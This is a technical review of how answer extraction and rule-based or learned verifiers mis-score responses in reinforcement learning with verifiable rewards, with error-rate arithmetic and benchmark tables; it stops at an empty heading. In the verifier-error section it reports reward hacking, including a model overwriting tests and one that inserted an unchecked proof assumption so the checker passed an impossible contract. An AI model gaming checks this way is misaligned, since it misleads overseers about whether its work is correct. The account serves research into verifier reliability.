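# Errors in answer extraction and learned verifiers as language models grow more capable

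## How does a model's answer become a reward, and where can errors enter?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic verifier marks every attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the attempts marked right more probable. The main attraction is that no person has to grade the attempts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek then popularised the approach with its model DeepSeek-R1.

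A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a response is correct and sets the reward accordingly. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and sometimes accept wrong ones. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so its mistakes can shape the model's behaviour. Whether these mistakes become rarer as models grow more capable depends a good deal on where in the process they arise.

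### From a response to a reward

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions at each step. They sampled 16 responses to each question from the policy (the model under training), drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities so that the responses differed. For maths problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it.

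Suppose a question asks for the probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of 36 marbles, 12 of them red. The reference answer is 1/3. One response reasons correctly for a page and ends with `\boxed{\frac{12}{36}}`, which typesets the fraction in a box. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the grading program as a sequence of three operations: extract, normalise and compare.

Extraction copies `\frac{12}{36}` from the box and discards the reasoning. Normalisation removes differences of notation that don't affect meaning, such as stray spaces or a second command for typesetting the same fraction. Comparison then tests the cleaned string against the reference, and verifiers differ in how they do this. A program that only compares strings treats 12/36 and 1/3 as different and returns 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai,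 Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair of fractions as an example of a correct answer that a verifier rejects. More elaborate programs try several comparisons in turn. One that Xin tested looks for an exact match, then for numerical agreement to within one part in 10,000, then for symbolic equality using an algebra library.

In principle, that cascade should accept 12/36 at the numerical stage. In Xin's test, it crashed on all 2,062 unreduced answers of this type and returned no verdict. A string normaliser from DeepSeek's maths work rejected all of them, though it isn't described as handling unreduced fractions. Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face, accepted all of them in its default setting. So a correct answer can produce a reward of 1, a reward of 0 or an error, depending on which software the trainer uses.

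Once every response has its 0 or 1, the learning algorithm turns the rewards into instructions for changing the policy. Guo and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against the others sampled for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group (16 in DeepSeek's run), mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is the response's advantage. Training makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change.

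If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If the verifier rejects the response ending in 12/36, that response's advantage drops to about −0.48, and training pushes the policy away from a sound solution. If it were the only correct response, all 16 rewards and advantages would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

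Accepting a wrong response can have a larger effect than rejecting a correct one. When all 16 responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest the formula can produce for a group of this size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

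### Kinds of verifier

Math-Verify is a rule-based verifier that extracts, normalises and compares answers using hand-written rules and symbolic algebra. A learned verifier is a language model that has been prompted or fine-tuned to check answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several learned verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. One was general-verifier, an existing open-source model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is generative, meaning that it writes out reasoning before its verdict. Another, xVerify, is discriminative and outputs the verdict directly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also built a hybrid, in which a learned verifier checks only the responses that the rules have rejected.

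All of these are reference-based, since they receive the known correct answer and only have to decide whether the response agrees with it. A reference-free verifier, such as a language model that sees only a problem and a proposed solution, must judge whether the solution is right without that answer. This task is closer to solving the problem than to matching two expressions. For programming, the usual verifier runs the submitted code against a set of tests, which serve as the reference.

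Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned verifiers for their reasoning tasks because they had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy learns to earn reward without doing the task. Rules are cruder but harder to exploit in this way.

### Where the errors enter

Gupta and Joshi locate verifier errors at four points in the training loop: the reference, the extraction, the checker or judge, and the policy's access to the checker.

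The reference answer itself may be wrong. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three questions with incorrect reference answers, found while re-examining rejected responses in a large maths dataset. When the reference is wrong, even a checker that compares answers to it perfectly will reject the right answer and reward a wrong one that matches.

Extraction fails when the program cannot find the answer or copies it in a form that the next step cannot read. A response that gives its answer in a sentence instead of in `\boxed{}` may receive no reward. Even punctuation can cause an error. Xin found that Math-Verify accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The software's settings matter as much as the choice of software, but publications seldom report them.

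The checker or judge may also reach the wrong verdict even when it receives the right string. Huang and colleagues give the examples of 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes", which rules for comparing expressions tend to miss because the equivalence depends on the question's context. Tolerances cause the opposite error by accepting wrong answers, and the cascade that Xin tested accepts 10,001 where the answer is 10,000. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language models acting as judges approved a response consisting only of a colon.

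Errors can also enter when the policy is able to alter the checker or the conditions of the check, especially in programming tasks, where it may be able to overwrite the tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a stated contract, and proof-checking software examines both. A submission can pass wrongly if it narrows the contract or includes a construct that tells the software to accept a step without proof. In one training episode, the contract was impossible to satisfy. The model detected this and inserted an unchecked assumption, and the software reported that every obligation was met. A separate audit of the submission caught the assumption and turned the reward into a penalty.

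### Counting the errors

Every error rate in this subject comes from the same four counts.

| | Response is correct | Response is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Verifier rejects | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, FN / (TP + FN). Recall, or the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, FP / (FP + TN), and the true negative rate is 1 − FPR. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, TP / (TP + FP).

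The two error rates can be combined into one number, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, which *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on evaluating binary predictions, traces to Youden in 1950. In RLVR, a correct response earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and an incorrect one earns FPR, so J is the difference between them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier is perfect when J is 1, does no better than chance when J is 0, and gives wrong answers a higher average reward than correct ones when J is below 0. In that paper's analysis, J also determines the direction of learning.

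These rates have different denominators. FNR divides by the number of responses that are actually correct, and FPR by the number that are actually incorrect. Both are column totals in the table. Precision divides by a row total, the number of responses the verifier accepted. The false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN), divides by the other row total, the number rejected, and gives the share of rejections that are mistaken. Some authors report it as though it were the FNR.

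The 38% figure that circulates in this literature is a share of rejected responses, but papers sometimes describe it incorrectly. Xu and colleagues had two language models recheck 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The abstract of *TinyV*, however, gives the figure as 38% of "model-generated responses". Cai and colleagues describe the number correctly in their text but present it as a false-negative rate in a caption, and Xin cites them for "false-negative rates near 38%".

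The FNR in the strict sense must have been much lower. Xu and colleagues sampled about a million responses, four for each of about 250,000 problems. If the verifier was right about nearly everything it accepted, the 87,000 wrongful rejections were roughly 10% of the correct responses, perhaps a little more, since some responses had no box and never reached the comparison. By contrast, Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based verifiers, and the remaining 14% is an FNR in the strict sense.

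The cascade in Xin's audit accepted 87.3% of the correct variants it received and crashed on the rest. Its recall is therefore 87.3% if crashes count as misses, or 100% if they are excluded. The lower figure seems right for training, at least if a crash earns no reward.

### The same verifier with a better model

Rates that divide by row totals change when the policy improves, even if the verifier behaves exactly as before. For example, a verifier with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 1% might judge 1,000 responses when 600 of them are correct, and another 1,000 after training, when 900 are correct.

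| | 600 correct | 900 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 540 | 810 |
| Correct responses rejected | 60 | 90 |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 4 | 1 |
| Incorrect responses rejected | 396 | 99 |
| All rejections | 456 | 189 |
| Mistaken share of rejections | 13% | 48% |
| Precision | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Overall accuracy of the verifier | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| J | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Nearly half of the rejections are now wrong, even though the verifier has not changed, because the policy produces far fewer of the incorrect responses that used to make up most rejections. The verifier would therefore seem much worse to someone auditing its rejections before and after training, but better to someone measuring its precision. The wrong rejections do affect training. Because rejections are rare at this stage, GRPO gives each one a large negative advantage (as much as −3.87 in a group of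 16), and in this example almost half of those penalties fall on correct responses.

The reverse happens on hard problems, where correct responses are so rare that even a low FPR can let through more incorrect responses than correct ones. Suppose the pass rate, the probability that a single sampled response is correct, is 1%. Out of 1,000 responses, the same verifier, with its FPR of 1%, accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and about 10 of the 990 incorrect ones, so its precision is below 50%.

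### Why scale could push the rates either way

That arithmetic doesn't show whether FNR and FPR change as models become more capable, and there are decent reasons to expect both increases and decreases.

Stronger models tend to follow formatting instructions better, which should remove extraction failures. On IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, Guo and colleagues report 46.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 83.3% for the final DeepSeek-R1. Both models started from the same base model, so the gain came from further training rather than size. A learned verifier may also improve with size, since a larger model can follow harder mathematics.

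However, a stronger policy also solves problems whose answers are harder to compare, which can raise the FNR even if the verifier's error rate on each type of answer stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a verifier rejects 2% of correct answers that are whole numbers and 40% of those that are intervals. If a weak model correctly solves 500 whole-number problems and 20 interval problems, the FNR is about 3.5%. If a stronger model solves the same 500 whole-number problems but 300 interval problems, the FNR is about 16%. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real verifiers, with recall falling as the models that wrote the responses grew stronger, which they attributed to complex questions that only the stronger models can answer.

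Wrong answers also change as models improve. A weak model's errors are often obvious, while a strong model may make one wrong step in an otherwise convincing solution, and a judge without a reference has to find that step. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a reference-free verifier's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged became stronger, which means its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

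## How often do answer extraction and rule-based checking fail?

On mathematics, rule-based verifiers rarely reward a wrong answer, but they reject roughly one correct answer in ten. Gupta and Joshi collect the main measurements. Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the responses the rules accepted were correct, while average recall, the share of correct responses accepted, ranged from 86% to 93%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues found that the rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Recall is much lower outside mathematics, falling to between 35% and 58% on general-science questions, presumably because more of the answers are phrases or quantities with units.

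An average of this kind doesn't show which correct answers a verifier rejects, or whether a different program would have accepted them.

### Rewrites that must be correct

Measuring a false negative rate (FNR) normally requires someone to decide which responses are correct. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a newline at the end or replacing a fraction with an equal one, so any rejection is a false negative. False positives can be found the same way, by checking whether rewrites that do change the value, such as adding 1, are accepted.

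Xin applied 43 transformations, sorted into 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from public maths datasets. Only 0.1% of the dataset answers use set or interval notation, so Xin generated another 2,000 to test these forms. The audit covered four verifiers and 307,420 verdicts. Two of the verifiers were the Math-Verify library in different settings. The default setting looks for LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics, and the other looks only for plain expressions.

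| Verifier | Correct rewrites in scope | Accepted | Crashed | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek string normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% | about 87% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% | about 42% |

Xin's scores range from 53.8% to 95.2%, but each covers only the formats that verifier claims to handle, so the inputs differed, although Xin describes them as identical. The string normaliser's score leaves out unreduced fractions and set notation, and the plain-expression setting's score leaves out about a quarter of the rewrites. This is fair to the software's developers, but a policy in training gets no reward for a rejected answer, whether or not the verifier claims to handle its format. The last column therefore counts every rewrite,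 using Xin's rejection rates for the excluded formats. With these included, the string normaliser no longer scores highest, and the range is about 42% to 87%.

The choice of setting affected the verdicts more than the choice of program did. Math-Verify's two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. The string normaliser and the cascade work quite differently, but their verdicts differed on only 0.4% of the rewrites for which both could return one.

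Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. The cascade failed only by crashing and the string normaliser only by rejecting, so the two programs need different repairs even though they accept about the same share of all the rewrites. If crashes counted as rejections, a program that crashed on every wrong answer in some format would appear to have an FPR of 0 on that format, even though it had checked none of those answers.

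In Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, not the difficult mathematical grammar that a Hugging Face guide had suggested when it reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. But the 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of rewrites in the test. Half of them (15,704) altered whitespace or punctuation, and only 634 involved sets. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of those involving sets, so sets would have caused a larger share of the failures if the test had included more of them.

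Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. The broad finding held, but the ranking at the top changed, with the cascade moving slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

### A tolerance that accepts wrong answers

The cascade was the only one of the four verifiers to accept answers that were wrong by exactly 1. For a response $a$ and a reference $r$, its numerical stage accepts when

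$$\frac{|a-r|}{|r|} \le 0.0001$$

If the response is too large by 1, the left side is $1/r$, which falls to 0.0001 when $r$ reaches 10,000. The program therefore rejects 10,000 when the reference is 9,999, because the error is 0.00010001, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. The accepted range widens in proportion to the reference, so with a reference of 1,000,000 the program accepts any whole number within 100 of it, including 200 wrong answers.

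Xin's results follow this arithmetic. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 others. The overall FPR for these answers was 16.0%, but that rate depends only on the share of references in the test that were 10,000 or more. The rate for this error would be 0% on a dataset whose answers were all below 10,000 and 100% on counting problems with answers in the millions.

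The tolerance is useful because 0.3333 may be an acceptable rounding of 1/3. But when the program applies it to whole numbers, it can accept wrong answers, since a difference of 1 usually means a mistake in the reasoning. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number would fix this.

### What real rejected answers look like

Xin's test covers formats that a model could produce, whereas Xu and colleagues examined answers that a model did produce. They gave the maths problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and checked its boxed answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program.

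Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as mistaken only if both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini judged the response correct, and 38.5% of rejections met this test. They read 200 of these cases themselves and disagreed with the models on only one, in which a component was missing. This is good evidence that the 87,000 rejections counted as mistaken really were. It doesn't show how many other mistaken rejections the two models missed, and because both had to agree, the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

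Prime Verifier rejected at least one response to 95,000 problems, and for 40,000 of these (42.1%) it rejected at least one correct response. The error rate also varied with the source of the problems. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of failure into seven classes with 31 subcategories and used Grok-3-mini to label the questions. Language differences were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation.

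| Class | Reference answer | Answer in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting and syntax | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Mathematical notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2 to the power −2/3 | 1 divided by the cube root of 4 |
| Representation of numbers | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

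Some of these, such as the semicolons, would be easy to fix. Others are correct only in context. "Odd" answers the question only if the question asked about a number of participants, and 85.71 is correct only if the question allowed rounding. Another example treats 3,14 as equal to 3.14, since some countries use a decimal comma, but in a different problem 3,14 could be a list of two numbers. A rule that always accepted these pairs would reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. A program that compares two strings can't avoid this tradeoff unless it also uses the question.

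This ordering of causes is a better guide to practice than Xin's because it comes from answers a model wrote. But it covers only one model, one verifier and one collection of problems, and another language model assigned the labels, so the order might well differ elsewhere.

### Reading a letter out of a response

Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of comparing expressions, since the answer is a single letter, but extracting that letter is still hard.

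Evaluation programs traditionally extract the letter with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "Answer:" followed by a capital letter. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early alternative, fine-tuned language models to read a response and copy out its final answer. On new tasks and responses, the smallest version, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly, compared with 74.38% for the regular expressions in the best existing evaluation program. The training data included responses with no valid answer, which xFinder was supposed to label as such.

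*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with human reading. Eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and four people identified the intended answer in 1,000 responses. The paper also tested a third method, token probabilities, which ignores the written response. This method adds "Answer:" after the question and picks the letter the model gives the highest probability. The table shows agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

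| Method | Free response | Step-by-step reasoning | Required answer format | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Token probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

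When the prompt fixed the answer format, 18 regular expressions did almost as well as a fine-tuned model, and both came close to human agreement. When models reasoned step by step, every automatic method fell further short of human agreement, which remained almost complete. This is a concern for RLVR, where the policy usually reasons at length before answering. Requiring a format also lowered the models' scores in science and mathematics subjects by 2.5 points compared with free responses, at least when xFinder extracted the answers.

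xFinder's errors also differed in kind from those of the regular expressions. A regular expression that finds no match returns nothing, and the response counts as wrong. xFinder tended to supply an answer where the human readers saw none. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another, and the larger xFinder labelled only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. With another 1,000 responses that argued for several options, it did so for 10.9%. The first figure matters less for training than it may seem, since an outcome reward usually depends on the last line alone and takes no account of the reasoning above it.

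A more serious fault appeared when Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder responses that committed to no option. On MMLU-Redux, one such prompt led the larger model to return a letter 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. The model was solving the problem itself instead of extracting an answer from the response. Used as a reward, it would have credited a response containing no answer on about 40% of questions. The smaller model returned a letter in up to 96.9% of cases but was right only 23.1% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options. The prompts were adversarial, so these error rates do not represent ordinary use.

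*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests "answer regeneration", a method that needs no separate extractor. It gives the model the question and its own response, adds "Answer:", and takes what the model produces next as the answer. On the original MMLU exam, each of five reasoning models scored between 1.2 and 5.0 points higher with regeneration than with the best of five extraction rules. Qwen3-8B beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models of the same family under the strictest rule, but the three ranked by size under regeneration.

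Jo and colleagues take the more intuitive ranking as a sign of greater accuracy, but the regenerating model may also add its own knowledge. R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored between 67.5% and 68.9% when models of about 1 billion parameters regenerated answers from its responses, and 72.1% when Qwen3-32B did so from the same responses. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from the regenerating model answering the question again, as xFinder did.

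### How far the scorer moves a benchmark score

When an extraction rule doesn't match the way a model writes its answers, the resulting score can be almost meaningless. Yu and colleagues scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with three evaluation frameworks and got 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. Jo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% on GSM8K under one rule and 93.5% under another. Differences this large are easy to notice, but Gupta and Joshi cite a shift of up to 10 points on MATH from answer extraction alone, which a reader could easily mistake for a real difference between models.

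The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates extraction from comparison. It applies three scorers to the same responses from two Qwen3 models, eight per problem. The prompt specified a last line beginning "Answer:", but earlier training had taught the models to put their answers in a box, and they often left out the line.

| Scorer | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 |
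|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only, compared as strings | 18.55% | 35.05% | 5.00% |
| "Answer:" line or box, compared as strings | 78.15% | 71.73% | 73.33% |
| Math-Verify, compared symbolically | 96.35% | 94.53% | 75.83% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, extracting the answer from the box added 59.6 points, and symbolic comparison added another 18.2. On AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, symbolic comparison added only 2.5 points because there is usually just one way to write the answer. The number of points lost by comparing strings therefore depends as much on the dataset as on the program.

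These are differences between scorers, and there are no human labels to show which verdicts were right. Most of the post's examples leave little doubt, such as 2√2 against √8. It is less clear whether Math-Verify should accept $x^2-2x+1$ where the reference is $(x-1)^2$, which would be a false positive if the problem had asked for a factorisation.

In this test, Math-Verify looked for both LaTeX and plain expressions, and it accepted 96.35% of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses. It can't have rejected more than about 4% of the correct ones unless it also accepted many wrong ones. By contrast, in its default setting it rejected 20% of the rewrites in Xin's audit. Xin acknowledges that the rewrites don't all occur equally often in real responses. The audit is useful for finding formats that fail, but its percentages don't predict the FNR on a model's actual output.

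Whether training appears to raise or lower a model's score can depend on the scorer. The post's second experiment trained the same models to reason more briefly, and they began to write plainer answers as a side effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the score from the "Answer:" line alone rose from 18.55% to 84.97%, while the score from Math-Verify fell from 96.35% to 93.00%.

Extraction errors caused much of the apparent loss. The trained models often followed the prompt and wrote an "Answer:" line with no box, and Math-Verify couldn't extract words, option letters, or fractions written without LaTeX from that line. A second pass that boxed the line's text before checking it recovered 3.23 points for the smaller model and 5.47 for the larger, compared with at most 0.73 before training. With the second pass, the larger model's 3.5-point loss becomes a gain of at least 1.2 points.

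### Replacing symbolic comparison with a judge

Symbolic comparison still fails on answers that an algebra library can't parse. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) presents such failures from two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and proposes using a language model to judge final answers. They report clear improvements over the symbolic method. A judge can recover answers that a parser misses, but a collection of parser failures can't show whether the judge would also accept wrong answers that the parser correctly rejects.

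On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, measured a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% for a language-model verifier, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based program. These figures come from one model in one set-up, and language-model verifiers vary a great deal.

Jo and colleagues asked several language models to grade short answers to trivia questions and compared the verdicts with human judgements on samples of 100. Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people considered correct. R1-Llama-8B accepted 64 of the 70 that people considered wrong. The fine-tuned verifier xVerify gave four of the five models under test a score of exactly 0%. This looks more like a fault in the set-up than a limit of the verifier, so the configuration can matter more than the method for model judges, as it can for rules.

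### Why most errors are rejections

A rule-based verifier gives a reward only if it finds an answer and one of its comparisons succeeds, so an answer in a format the programmers didn't foresee gets 0 by default. A wrong answer earns a reward only if it happens to match the reference, which is rare because there are so many possible numbers and expressions. Even when extraction copies the wrong part of a response, the result will rarely match. The usual exceptions come from rules that someone has deliberately loosened, like the cascade's tolerance.

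Configuration matters so much for the same reason. Each setting determines which formats the program can read, and a model tends to reuse the same few formats. If the program can't read those formats, it can miss most of the correct answers, as it did with the "Answer:" line, and a small change to the extraction rule can then recover them.

Extraction errors are more likely to produce false positives on multiple-choice questions, because a letter picked at random from four options is right a quarter of the time. Jo and colleagues describe a rule that took the last single capital letter in a response and extracted the "C" from a unit of measurement. When a question asks which statement is not correct, a rule that searches for "is correct" may extract an option that the model had ruled out. Errors like these can also produce false negatives.

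False rejections also tend to cluster by question. If the reference answer is an interval and the policy usually writes inequalities, the verifier may reject every correct attempt at that question but accept every correct attempt at another. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for verifier failures among eight responses to the same question, where 0 would mean that the failures were unrelated and 1 that they always occurred together. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions, but an FNR of 10% doesn't mean that each correct response has the same 10% chance of rejection.

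## Do extraction errors shrink as models grow stronger and follow instructions better?

A rule-based verifier can reject a correct answer because the answer isn't in the expected place, or because the verifier extracts it but fails to match it to an equivalent reference answer. Misplaced answers tend to become rarer as models improve, though this seems to come more from training in one particular format than from better instruction following. Matching failures don't become rarer as models improve, and they are more common on harder questions.

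### Obeying format instructions

Within a family of models, larger ones usually follow instructions better. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced the MathIF benchmark in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It has 420 maths problems, each with one to three added constraints that a short program can check, such as using no commas, staying under 500 words or ending with a set phrase. The table shows how often 13 of the 23 reasoning models they tested met all of a problem's constraints.

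| Family | 1.5–1.7B | 4B | 7–8B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30.2% | 44.1% | 37.9% | 50.7% | 43.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 17.1% | – | 26.4% | 39.3% | 42.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama | – | – | 22.1% | – | – | 41.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | – | – | 13.6% | – | 15.5% | – |

The best model complied with the constraints only half the time, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Training seems to matter at least as much as size. The 32-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning to a base model with no instruction tuning first, scored below every distilled model in the table. But instruction tuning doesn't guarantee compliance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct met all the constraints on only 9% of problems.

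These scores are a poor guide to whether a model will box its answer, though, because a model can fail to follow almost every unfamiliar instruction and still box its answers by default. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models that also went straight from base model to RL, scored 9% on MathIF. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) included the same model among six pairs of base and RL-trained models. Across those pairs, 96% to 97% of the free-form maths responses with a readable answer contained a box.

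Models generally follow instructions less well when they reason step by step. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 15 models with and without a prompt to reason before answering. On IF-Eval, 13 of 14 models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while two of the strongest models lost very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%. Stronger models did not reliably avoid the decline, however, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points.

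Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning tended to help models follow structural instructions, such as producing valid JSON or wrapping the whole output in quotation marks, but hurt with word limits and bans on capital letters. It also led models to add commentary after a phrase that was supposed to come last. Boxing an answer is a structural request, so the overall fall on IF-Eval probably overstates the harm to answer extraction. Added commentary could still cause a program that takes the last match in a response to extract the wrong answer.

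Fu and colleagues report that training a model to reason often makes it worse at following instructions, whether the training uses RL or imitates a stronger model's long solutions. In *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed instructions almost as well after GRPO training on tool use as before. Its score fell from 62.4% to 59.8% on IF-Eval and from 60.8% to 59.4% on ComplexBench, which tests nested instructions. The training was still strong enough to change the model's behavior, since it raised the rate at which the model invented tools from 34.8% to 90.2%. Yin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and didn't train it on mathematics, either of which might explain why the decline was small.

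All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Lyu provides limited evidence about newer ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read 2,720 responses and were asked to return a line of JSON for each. Both models returned a usable line for 2,719 of them within three attempts. Outright format failures seem to have become rare for models at this level, although the request was simple and the models had no long problem to solve first.

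### How training teaches the format

RL strongly pushes a model toward whatever format the extractor expects. Suppose a policy attempts a question 16 times and answers correctly 8 times, but boxes only 2 of those 8 answers. If the extractor reads only boxed answers, those 2 responses get a reward of 1 and the other 14 get 0. Under GRPO, the 2 boxed correct answers get an advantage of +2.65, while the 6 unboxed correct answers get −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

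Training therefore makes the policy more likely to box its answers. Once it boxes every answer, its measured accuracy on this question rises from 12.5% to 50%, although it solves the problem no more often than before. The policy probably learns this quickly because the same change earns reward on every question, whereas better reasoning about geometry may not help with algebra. But it must already box its answers occasionally, because a group with no boxes earns no reward.

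Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured how much of an RL gain comes from better formatting. They scored three models on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K before and after RL, using a strict scorer and a lenient one. The gain in the strict score equals the gain in the lenient score, which reflects better answers, plus the reduction in the gap between the two scores, which reflects better formatting.

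| Model | Strict score before RL | Strict score after RL | Points from formatting | Points on the lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +59.7 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +26.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +14.1 | −0.2 |

Formatting accounts for 93% of the smallest model's gain, 84% of SmolLM2's and all of the largest model's. The 7-billion-parameter model had much less formatting to learn, as one would expect if stronger models follow formatting instructions better from the start. It also had little room to improve its answers, because GSM8K is easy for a model of that size. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact shares may not be typical.

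Models trained to box their answers can keep doing so when a user asks for another format. Chang and colleagues found that this training could make models worse at reporting an answer in the format the prompt requested, and that the responses that failed to do so usually still contained a box. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports a similar problem with Qwen3 models, which were asked for a line beginning "Answer:". The larger model was no better at following this instruction. On AIME 2024, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.08% when a program read only that line, compared with 5.00% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When the program also read boxes, the larger model scored 76.67%.

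### How much of a reported gain is formatting?

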